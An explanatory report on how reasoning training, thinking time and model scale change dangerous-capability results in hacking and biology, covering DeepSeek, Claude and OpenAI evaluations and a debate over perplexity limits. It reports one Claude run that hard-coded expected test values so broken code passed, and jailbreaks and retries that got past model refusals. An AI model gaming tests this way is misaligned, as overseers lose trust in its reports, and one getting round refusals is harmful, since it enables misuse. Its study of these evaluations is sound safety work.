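Nobody has published a clean before-and-after comparison of V3 and R1 on hacking, and METR's time horizons don't provide one because they combine hacking with other tasks. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested R1, an updated R1 and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 against four American models, but did not include the original V3. V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models. It trailed most in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

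CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Like the METR results, its findings suggest that a model can come close to the leaders on question-and-answer tests and still be well behind as an agent. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on GPQA Diamond it was only six points behind GPT-5.5. Averaging over five subjects, CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months.

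The evidence on biology is thinner. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other model in an Anthropic safety test, which asked for information related to biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said the model had no blocks at all against providing this information, but that DeepSeek's models were probably not dangerous yet. He did not say which model Anthropic had tested or give any scores, and Anthropic did not publish the questions or the results for other models. His remarks are mainly about missing refusals and do not show whether R1 knew more biology than V3, or whether its answers were right.

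R1 probably improved on biology quizzes, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, of which 31%, or nearly 7,000, were about biology. But its higher GPQA score also reflects physics and chemistry questions, and DeepSeek published no test of whether R1 could troubleshoot a laboratory experiment, which OpenAI did test with o1.

### What DeepSeek reported about risk

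DeepSeek's own safety report is about whether R1 would answer harmful requests. It has no CTF challenges, no tests of help with biological weapons and no human uplift trial. The results date from after R1's release, since DeepSeek collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025.

On DeepSeek's set of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25% of the time and V3 18%. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, R1's rate rose to 86% and V3's to 36%. For this pair, the move to a reasoning model changed how easily a user could misuse the model much more than it changed METR's measure of autonomy. CAISI later found the same weakness in the updated R1, which complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

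DeepSeek's website and app use a second check, in which V3 reviews suspicious conversations. This check reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4%, but it isn't included when someone downloads the model. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training could remove a public model's protections. They did not measure how much more workable the plans were.

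### Why open weights matter

Users can run a closed model like o1 only through the developer's service, so the developer can limit thinking time, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. DeepSeek published the weights of V3-Base and R1, which are the numbers each model learned in training, so it could do none of this for the copies people had downloaded. Anyone with enough computing power could let R1 think for longer or make more attempts, connect it to better tools, or train it further.

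R1 shows how much later training can add. An evaluator who tested V3 in December 2024 would have found that the chat model solved 39% of the AIME problems. The base model was already public, and within a month of V3's release, a few hundred thousand dollars of further training had doubled that score. R1 solved 80% of the problems on an average attempt, and it found a correct answer to 90% when it had 64 attempts at each.

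DeepSeek also showed that reasoning ability takes little compute to copy. It trained smaller public models from other companies on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. One with 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, reached 73% on the AIME. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 47%.

A safety test of an open model therefore covers only the version tested, and other people can go on improving the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) adds that open release is irreversible. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

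### The gap between open and closed models in hacking

How much this matters depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. In October 2026, Lee and Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability was smaller, about four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

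In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each tested one skill and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute considered the second result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its set-up for them.

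These gaps indicate how long defenders have to prepare, but an open model can be useful to an attacker without matching the best closed one. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI had also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

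GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are a similar pair to V3 and R1. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Z.ai advertised hacking ability as one of those gains. The later training was not necessarily all reasoning training, so this is not a second clean test of the effect of reasoning training. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August, so hacking tests of GLM-5.2 were out of date within about two months, without any change to the base model.

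## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: one model tested with more and less thinking

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 gives a rough idea of what reasoning training adds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, allows a different comparison because the same model can either answer directly or think first. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train it to think, and calls the feature extended thinking. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that turning the feature on gives the same model more time rather than switching to another model. Developers can also set a thinking budget, a maximum number of tokens for thinking.

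Any difference between the two modes therefore comes from test-time compute, not from reasoning training, which also changed the model's direct answers. Anthropic measured Claude 3.7's overall progress by comparing it with its chat predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had roughly matched o1 on several of the US and UK institutes' tests. That comparison reflects everything Anthropic changed between the two models, not just the thinking.

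Additional thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more in mathematics than in biology. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

### Biology tests

Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 from different stages of training, with and without extended thinking where it could. Its tests for biological risks always used extended thinking, along with best-of-N sampling, which means picking the best of several answers. Even so, most of the scores in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* are close to those of Claude 3.5.

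The two Claude models scored about the same on a virology test from SecureBio, and both beat the human experts. OpenAI had also used the test's questions for o1. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong ones. Experts averaged 22.1%, partly because they did well only in their own specialities, so a model could beat them and still get most of the questions wrong.

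Anthropic also tested Claude 3.7 on 33 questions about biological weapons, written by biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte. Outside experts marked the answers by hand and compared them with answers from people with relevant PhDs. Claude 3.7 did better than the PhDs on 17 questions. This was about the same as Claude 3.5's score and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. The experts noticed that thinking often did not seem to improve the answers, which were much like Claude 3.5's. Three months later, Anthropic reported a score of 18 for both models, so a difference of one question means little.

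The most direct evidence on the effect of thinking comes from LAB-Bench, the biology test that US AISI had used on o1. Anthropic chose four of its multiple-choice tasks: reading scientific figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA), working with DNA and protein sequences, and planning DNA cloning. Claude 3.7 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 on all four, but when Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 more time to think, only its ProtocolQA score improved.

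Some of this improvement, like o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, may have come from ruling out wrong options. The flat results on the other three tasks also need some caution, because a bigger budget allows more thinking but doesn't require it. On the AIME, Anthropic found that Claude generally stopped before reaching its limit. If it also stopped early on short biology questions, the amount of thinking may not have differed much between the limits Anthropic compared.

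### The planning trial

Anthropic's most realistic biology test measured how much Claude helped people write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants had 12 hours over two days. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

Anthropic ran the trial with outside participants, recruited through the company Sepal AI, and with its own employees. The outsiders scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it. The employees scored 27% without and 57% with. Both groups scored about 2.1 times as high with Claude. Scores varied much more among people who had Claude, and one employee reached 91%. But every plan, including the best, contained at least one critical failure that would have stopped it from working.

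Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while five times would add significant risk. It derived these figures for a hypothetical real-world trial and applied similar ones to the written trial as a precaution. A fivefold uplift was impossible in the written trial, because five times a control score of 24% is 120%. Reaching 2.8 times would have required average scores of 67% for the outsiders and 76% for the employees. Anthropic had also decided in advance that an average of 80% would indicate that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

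Claude helped people in the trial write better plans, but the trial gives little evidence about whether thinking was the reason. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 performed about as well as Claude 3.5, but the comparison was rough. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that the outsiders used two preview versions of Claude 3.7, only one described as helpful-only, and that the employees used either a third preview or the public version of Claude 3.5. The public version presumably still refused some requests, which would make its similar result more impressive. Nobody in the trial used the final Claude 3.7, although Anthropic checked that its scores on automated tests were in the same range as those of the earlier versions.

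### Hacking and software work

The improvement in hacking was easier to see. Anthropic used capture-the-flag (CTF) style challenges, most of which allowed 30 attempts. Claude 3.7 solved 13 of the 23 easy challenges, which would take a person less than three hours each, and 4 of the 13 medium ones, which would take three to five. Claude 3.5 had solved 11 and 2. Anthropic did not try the hardest challenges because Claude had solved so few of the medium ones.

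Claude 3.7 was best at attacking web applications, where it solved six of seven easy challenges and the only medium one. It solved none of the four challenges that required taking apart a compiled program. Without special help, it also solved none of the four that involved moving through several connected machines. On Cybench, the public set that US AISI had used for o1, it solved 15 of 34 challenges, and Claude 3.5 solved 14. Solving four more of the 36 challenges in Anthropic's own set and one more on Cybench is a modest improvement.

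Longer thinking probably didn't cause the improvement, because according to Anthropic, the published comparisons on Cybench and on web, cryptography and server-attack challenges used Claude 3.7 without extended thinking. Reasoning training could still have helped, since it also affects the model's direct answers, but so could other training in tool use. The scaffold also prompted the model to reason and reflect in writing between steps, which a chat model can do too.

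Tools made a much larger difference in simulated company networks of 25 to 50 machines. Claude could not complete an attack on any of these networks by itself. With Incalmo, a toolset from Carnegie Mellon University researchers that handles the low-level details, Claude extracted all the target data from two of the three networks within five attempts. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate danger because the tools did not yet work outside those test scenarios.

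Claude 3.7 was still far from Anthropic's threshold for software engineering. It solved an average of 9.65 (23%) of 42 SWE-bench Verified problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and the threshold was 50%. It came closer on a METR task that involves removing near-duplicate lines from a file, passing 4 of 30 attempts when 6 would have met the threshold. On four research engineering problems from RE-Bench, its small gain over Claude 3.5 was within the noise.

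One run shows how an agent can find a good solution and still submit a worse one. Anthropic asked Claude to speed up a program that trains a language model, and Claude made it seven times faster, compared with four times for the human reference solution. While trying to speed it up further, Claude broke some of the calculations. It then wrote the values the tests expected into the program instead of returning to the working version. The final program passed its tests but ran more slowly than the version Claude had abandoned.

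### Why Anthropic stayed at ASL-2

A model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and use them. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold to release with ASL-2 safeguards.

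Several biology tests no longer supported that conclusion. Claude had passed the human baseline in virology, and LAB-Bench scores were so high that Anthropic had stopped treating it as a test that could rule out danger. In another test, Claude worked as an agent on 13 parts covering the steps of acquiring a pathogen. It scored 69.7%. A score below 50% would have counted as evidence that ASL-3 was unnecessary, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was needed.

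The case for ASL-2 therefore depended mainly on the planning trial, the 33 knowledge questions and expert probing. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it was sometimes more accurate than Claude 3.5 but still made errors that would have prevented success. The news site Hvylya, summarising a TIME investigation, reported that worrying results from a controlled trial led Anthropic to delay the release by ten days.

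Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, even though it considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet sufficiently far from the threshold. It had reason not to rely too heavily on its measurements, because it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how uplift in a written trial translates into real-world uplift. After the release, it decided to put stronger protections on its next top model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), was to start improving the protections before they became essential.

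### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 together with Claude Sonnet 4. Both can answer directly or use extended thinking. Anthropic repeated the planning trial with groups of eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 42%, and people with Opus 4 63%. All of them still made critical errors.

Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the uplift was 2.53 times from Opus 4 and 1.53 times from Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7's uplift had been 2.1 times under the earlier rubric. Since a change of rubric could move the result that much, the large gap between the models under the same rubric is more informative than Opus 4's exact distance from the 2.8 limit. Participants could use Claude's Research tools, so some of the uplift may have come from better searching.

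| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift under the updated rubric | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts, of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Questions on engineering harmless organisms, average score | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Software problems of more than an hour, of 42 | 9.65 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
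| METR's near-duplicates task, share of attempts passed | 13% | 28% | 33% |

Opus 4 also did substantially better than Claude 3.7 on two sets of agentic virology tasks. It scored 0.83 on one, above the 80% threshold, and 0.72 on the other. Anthropic traced the improvement mainly to the parts on designing genetic sequences on a computer, rather than writing laboratory protocols. Deloitte's specialists reported substantially higher risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and several outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But Opus 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 on the weapons knowledge questions, so that test alone would not have shown the change.

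Anthropic called the move to ASL-3 precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The uplift of 2.53 was under the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The company therefore added classifiers (separate models that block a narrow range of weapons-related material) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

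The decision was less optional than the word "precautionary" can suggest. As Anthropic explained when it announced the change, its policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had determined that Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were far enough below the threshold, but could not do so for Opus 4.

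### Was thinking unhelpful, or were the tests too easy?

Claude 3.7's flat biology scores have two plausible explanations. Thinking may help little on questions that are hard because of the knowledge they require. Or Claude 3.5 may already have scored so close to the tests' ceiling that they could show little further improvement.

Later work on general knowledge supports the first explanation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two percentage points from nearly three times as much thinking. Some models also gave more wrong answers,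 mainly because they attempted questions they had declined to answer after less thinking.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, are arbitrary and can't be worked out from the question. Whatever the model knows about them is already in its weights, and thinking can bring out or rearrange that information but cannot add to it. The argument doesn't apply to answers that a model can work out. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning thinking on can help even when thinking for longer does not.

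The ProtocolQA result fits this explanation well, because a reader can often work out the error in a protocol from what went wrong. The sequence questions fit less well, because many of them require several steps of careful manipulation. Longer thinking should help with that, yet it did not improve Claude's score. Thinking probably did little for recall, but that can't fully explain the LAB-Bench results.

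A ceiling is most plausible for the cloning questions, where Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 scored above the human baseline. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a harder successor to LAB-Bench, also notes that models have overtaken people on the original cloning questions, but cautions that the human scores have limitations. A ceiling can't explain a score of 17 out of 33 on the weapons questions, or scores below the human baseline on reading figures. Opus 4 also later beat Claude 3.7 on cloning, protocols and sequences, so even those tests had room for higher scores.

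The evidence better supports the idea that Claude 3.5 was already strong in virology. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on the virology test within a year. Claude 3.5, a chat model, passed the experts before any reasoning model did. Some of o1's lead over GPT-4o in virology may therefore reflect GPT-4o's weakness in the subject compared with the best chat model of the time.

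The ability to think does not explain why Opus 4 needed ASL-3 either. Sonnet 4 had the same thinking mode, but people who used it scored 21 points lower in the planning trial than people who used Opus 4. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so size is a likely reason for the gap, although Anthropic has not published the size of either model. The trial also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one, which may account for some of the gap.

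## GPT-4.5 and o3: larger scale compared with reasoning training

In February 2025 OpenAI ran largely the same dangerous capability tests on deep research, which uses an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing, and GPT-4.5, its largest chat model. Changes to the tests had made GPT-4o and o1 hard to compare, but they matter much less here because OpenAI published the two sets of results two days apart.

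GPT-4.5 shows roughly what OpenAI could achieve by scaling up pretraining instead of training a model to reason. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, but does not disclose its size or training compute. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model. On most of the dangerous capability tests, it scored below o1, deep research and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

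### Hacking and software work

For its capture-the-flag (CTF) tests, OpenAI gave each model over 100 public challenges and a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved when given 12 attempts at each. The results for the newer reasoning models come from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and o1's are from December 2024.

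| Model | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Deep research, without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Deep research solved 47% of the professional challenges, while GPT-4.5 solved 2%. Deep research solved more with browsing, mainly because it found published solutions.

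At every level, deep research succeeded more often with one attempt than GPT-4.5 did with twelve. OpenAI calculated single-attempt success rates of 59%, 39% and 18% for deep research, after discarding runs in which it had found hints or solutions online.

Size does not explain the reasoning models' lead either. o4-mini is smaller than o3 and answers factual questions much less accurately. It scored 20% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while o3 scored 49%. o4-mini still solved 41% of the professional challenges.

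o1's scores complicate the picture. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on the high-school and college challenges, although o1 had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not. OpenAI later fixed faults in a few challenges, fewer than 10% of the set, so o1's scores may be a little low. But most of the improvement clearly came after o1, in less than three months. Whatever OpenAI changed between o1 and the early o3 mattered more for hacking than the original step from a chat model to a reasoning model.

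The most likely change is practice with tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach deep research to search, click, read files and run Python code. It attributed o3 and o4-mini's CTF results to better tool use and to their ability to make use of long runs. Training with tools is still reasoning training in the broad sense, because it rewards completed tasks. But it differs from R1's training, because DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on short problems, which hardly improved it as an agent.

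Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a challenge takes 40 steps and any mistake ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 7,500 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about once in eight. Real challenges are more forgiving because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but a model trained to notice its mistakes also benefits more from that chance to recover.

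GPT-4.5 also trailed deep research on longer software tasks. It fixed 38% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68% for deep research, and scored 40% on OpenAI's tasks related to acquiring resources, compared with 78%. It completed 20% of paid freelance programming jobs, while deep research completed about 46%. The two models tied at 79% on the coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, which are short and self-contained. They also tied at 11% on the machine learning competitions in MLE-bench, as did o1 and o3-mini, so reasoning training did not help with every long task.

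METR put GPT-4.5's time horizon at around 30 minutes and judged its performance to be between GPT-4o's and o1's. Making the chat model larger therefore improved its performance as an agent, but by less than reasoning training did.

### What o3 still could not do

o3's 59% on professional challenges sounds close to professional skill, but harder tests showed large gaps. OpenAI built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to find weaknesses for itself and combine them to reach a goal. One imitates the network of a small online shop. The other has only two machines and is deliberately easier.

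OpenAI tested the models with the goal alone, with the goal and a rough plan, and with partial code for the solution. Without the code, no model solved either network in any of 12 attempts. Given the code, o3 and o4-mini solved the shop network fairly reliably, while earlier models struggled and sometimes did not read the code properly. On the easier network, o1 and o3-mini could also succeed with the code.

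So on the shop network, o3 improved on o1 mainly in carrying out a solution that someone else had largely worked out. That fits OpenAI's explanation that better tool use and instruction following made the difference. It also means that success on CTF challenges, where the solver knows a flaw exists, did not carry over to finding a path through an unfamiliar network.

Pattern Labs, a security company that tested both models for OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was 51% at avoiding detection, 29% in simulated network attacks and 29% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. o4-mini did about as well overall, solving 14 easy and 9 medium challenges.

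Pattern Labs saw some strategic planning in o3's runs, but also cases where the model mistook a minor setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. More thinking does not automatically fix this error, since the model has to judge correctly how well its plan is going. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### Biology

GPT-4.5 came much closer to deep research in biology, at least on multiple-choice questions.

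| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 72% | 68% without browsing, 72% with |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 56% | 55% to 62% with browsing |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 18% | 27% without browsing, 28% with |

On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-4.5 without web access matched deep research with browsing and beat deep research without browsing by four points. GPT-4o had already scored 67% in September 2024, which weakens this result as evidence for the effect of scale. A much larger model and a much better reasoner each gained only about five points over GPT-4o, so the test may not leave much room for improvement.

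The virology result is more informative because it suggests that reasoning training may not explain all of o1's gain over GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 41% on these questions, GPT-4.5 56% and o1 59%, so GPT-4.5, a larger chat model, gained 15 points over GPT-4o, compared with o1's 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also not a reasoning model, had strong virology results too.

Reasoning models kept a clearer lead over GPT-4.5 when they had to find a fault and explain how to fix it without a list of options. On open-ended ProtocolQA, GPT-4.5 scored six points below o1 and ten below deep research. Ten points is only about 11 of the 108 questions, but BioLP-Bench, the other open-ended troubleshooting test, gave a similar result. GPT-4.5 scored 29%, while deep research and o3-mini scored above the experts' average of 38%.

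The gap also appeared in long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The pre-mitigation version of GPT-4.5 scored below 20% on two stages, including 0% on one. Pre-mitigation deep research, without browsing, scored above 20% on every stage. This fits the hacking results, because writing a long, consistent plan is more like completing a multi-step task than recalling a fact.

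Overall, scale nearly matched reasoning training on questions that mainly required knowledge, but did less well on troubleshooting and far worse on multi-step work with tools. OpenAI's persuasion tests don't fit this pattern neatly. In a game where one model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, o3-mini 62% and deep research 24%. Conversational skill, or the safety training that discourages manipulation, may matter more there than scale or reasoning.

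### Differences other than reasoning

Besides size and reasoning training, GPT-4.5 and deep research also differed in elicitation. OpenAI ran its resource acquisition tasks on a simple scaffold it had written for o1, and METR also used a scaffold optimised for o1. Both choices could have lowered GPT-4.5's results. GPT-4.5 scored 25% on the resource tasks before refusal training and 40% after, which shows how much results could vary between two versions of the same model.

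On CTF challenges, however, the descriptions of the set-up are the same for both models. GPT-4.5 might have failed some challenges because the scaffold suited it poorly, but it still solved more than half of the high-school-level ones. It seems unlikely that the scaffold alone would have reduced its professional-level score from near 47% to 2%.

Training in tool use is a more serious problem for the comparison. Deep research practiced using commands and files, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its lead a chat model could have gained from the same practice without long chains of thought. OpenAI has not published results for such a model.

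GPT-4.5 may also have benefited indirectly from reasoning training. OpenAI trained it partly on data derived from smaller models. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 could have picked up some of their behavior, as V3 did when DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help train it. The comparison would then understate the effect of reasoning training.

OpenAI's system cards did not rule out the remaining possibility, that o1 and o3 had better base models than GPT-4o. In late 2026, as part of a proposal for slowing AI development, the company released measurements directly relevant to this question.

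### Perplexity and the dispute over what it captures

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss.

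In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to help set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

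The examples in Kaplan's reply, which the Japanese site oaoage collected in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include the four OpenAI models most relevant here. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index of general ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

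GPT-4.5, which had a better base model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June and October 2024 versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 respectively.

This is good evidence against the idea that o1 and o3 owed their lead to much better base models, but it is not conclusive. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase. A developer could add a large amount of biology to the pretraining text without changing how well the model predicts code, so the figures support the conclusion about hacking more strongly than the one about biology. The index scores also include the benefit of thinking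 for longer, so the 22 points are not the effect of training alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Pachocki and Kaplan were mainly arguing about policy. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind a week later.

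Kaplan objected that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could also shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Worst of all, a limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. By Kaplan's figures, a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much better at hacking.

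The two sides partly agree. OpenAI had itself acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, as overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a better base model should raise what every later stage of training can achieve, even though the loss does not measure how much of that potential a developer has already used. Mowshowitz (2026) took a middle position in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calling perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

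Ivanov's analysis of open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a rough idea of how much progress the measure would miss. It compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's general capability index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov was not sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

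A better base model can also improve the reasoning a model does without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Some of what looks like knowledge in a large chat model's direct answers may therefore be unwritten reasoning, so it is risky to divide tests too neatly into knowledge questions, which reward scale, and reasoning questions, which reward reasoning training.

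Better pretraining has probably accounted for a larger share of capability gains since 2025. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 (about 0.91) and o3, so the first reasoning models were an unusually clear case of progress without much better pretraining. Cotra and Denain found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better base models are therefore again a strong alternative explanation for any gain in recent OpenAI models.

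### Expressing reasoning as training compute

Another approach is to ask how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated this in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in three steps:

1. They fit a curve to the scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to show how a benchmark score rises with pretraining compute.
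2. They take a reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much pretraining compute a chat model would need to match it.
3. They divide that amount by the compute used for the reasoning model's chat counterpart.

For example, suppose the curve predicts 50% for a chat model trained with a certain amount of compute and 70% for one trained with ten times as much. If the first model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

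On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across that test and two sets of mathematics problems, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their chat counterparts, so reasoning training gave the benefit of a much larger model for little extra compute.

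They also used Claude to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking turned off, and turning it on added about as much again. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold gain split evenly would be a little over threefold from each. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Claude 3.7 also wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking, so the gain attributed to training includes some effect of extra computing during use.

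Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit the curves to, and some of the pairs were guesses. For instance, o3 may have been based on GPT-4.1, another chat model, instead of GPT-4o. They also ignored other improvements in training methods over the same period, which could have made their estimates too low.

The figure of ten should not be applied to dangerous capabilities in general, because none of the benchmarks behind it tests hacking or laboratory work. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of a wider set of benchmarks. The weakest results included those for writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

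An earlier article from Epoch AI suggests why the benefit varies so much. Reasoning training should work best on tasks that pretraining text covers well and where a computer can check answers easily. CTF challenges meet both conditions, since people publish many solutions and a program can check the flag immediately. Pretraining text doesn't cover little-known laboratory facts well, and a computer can't easily check the results of physical experiments. The results for GPT-4.5 and deep research fit this explanation well, though they don't prove it.

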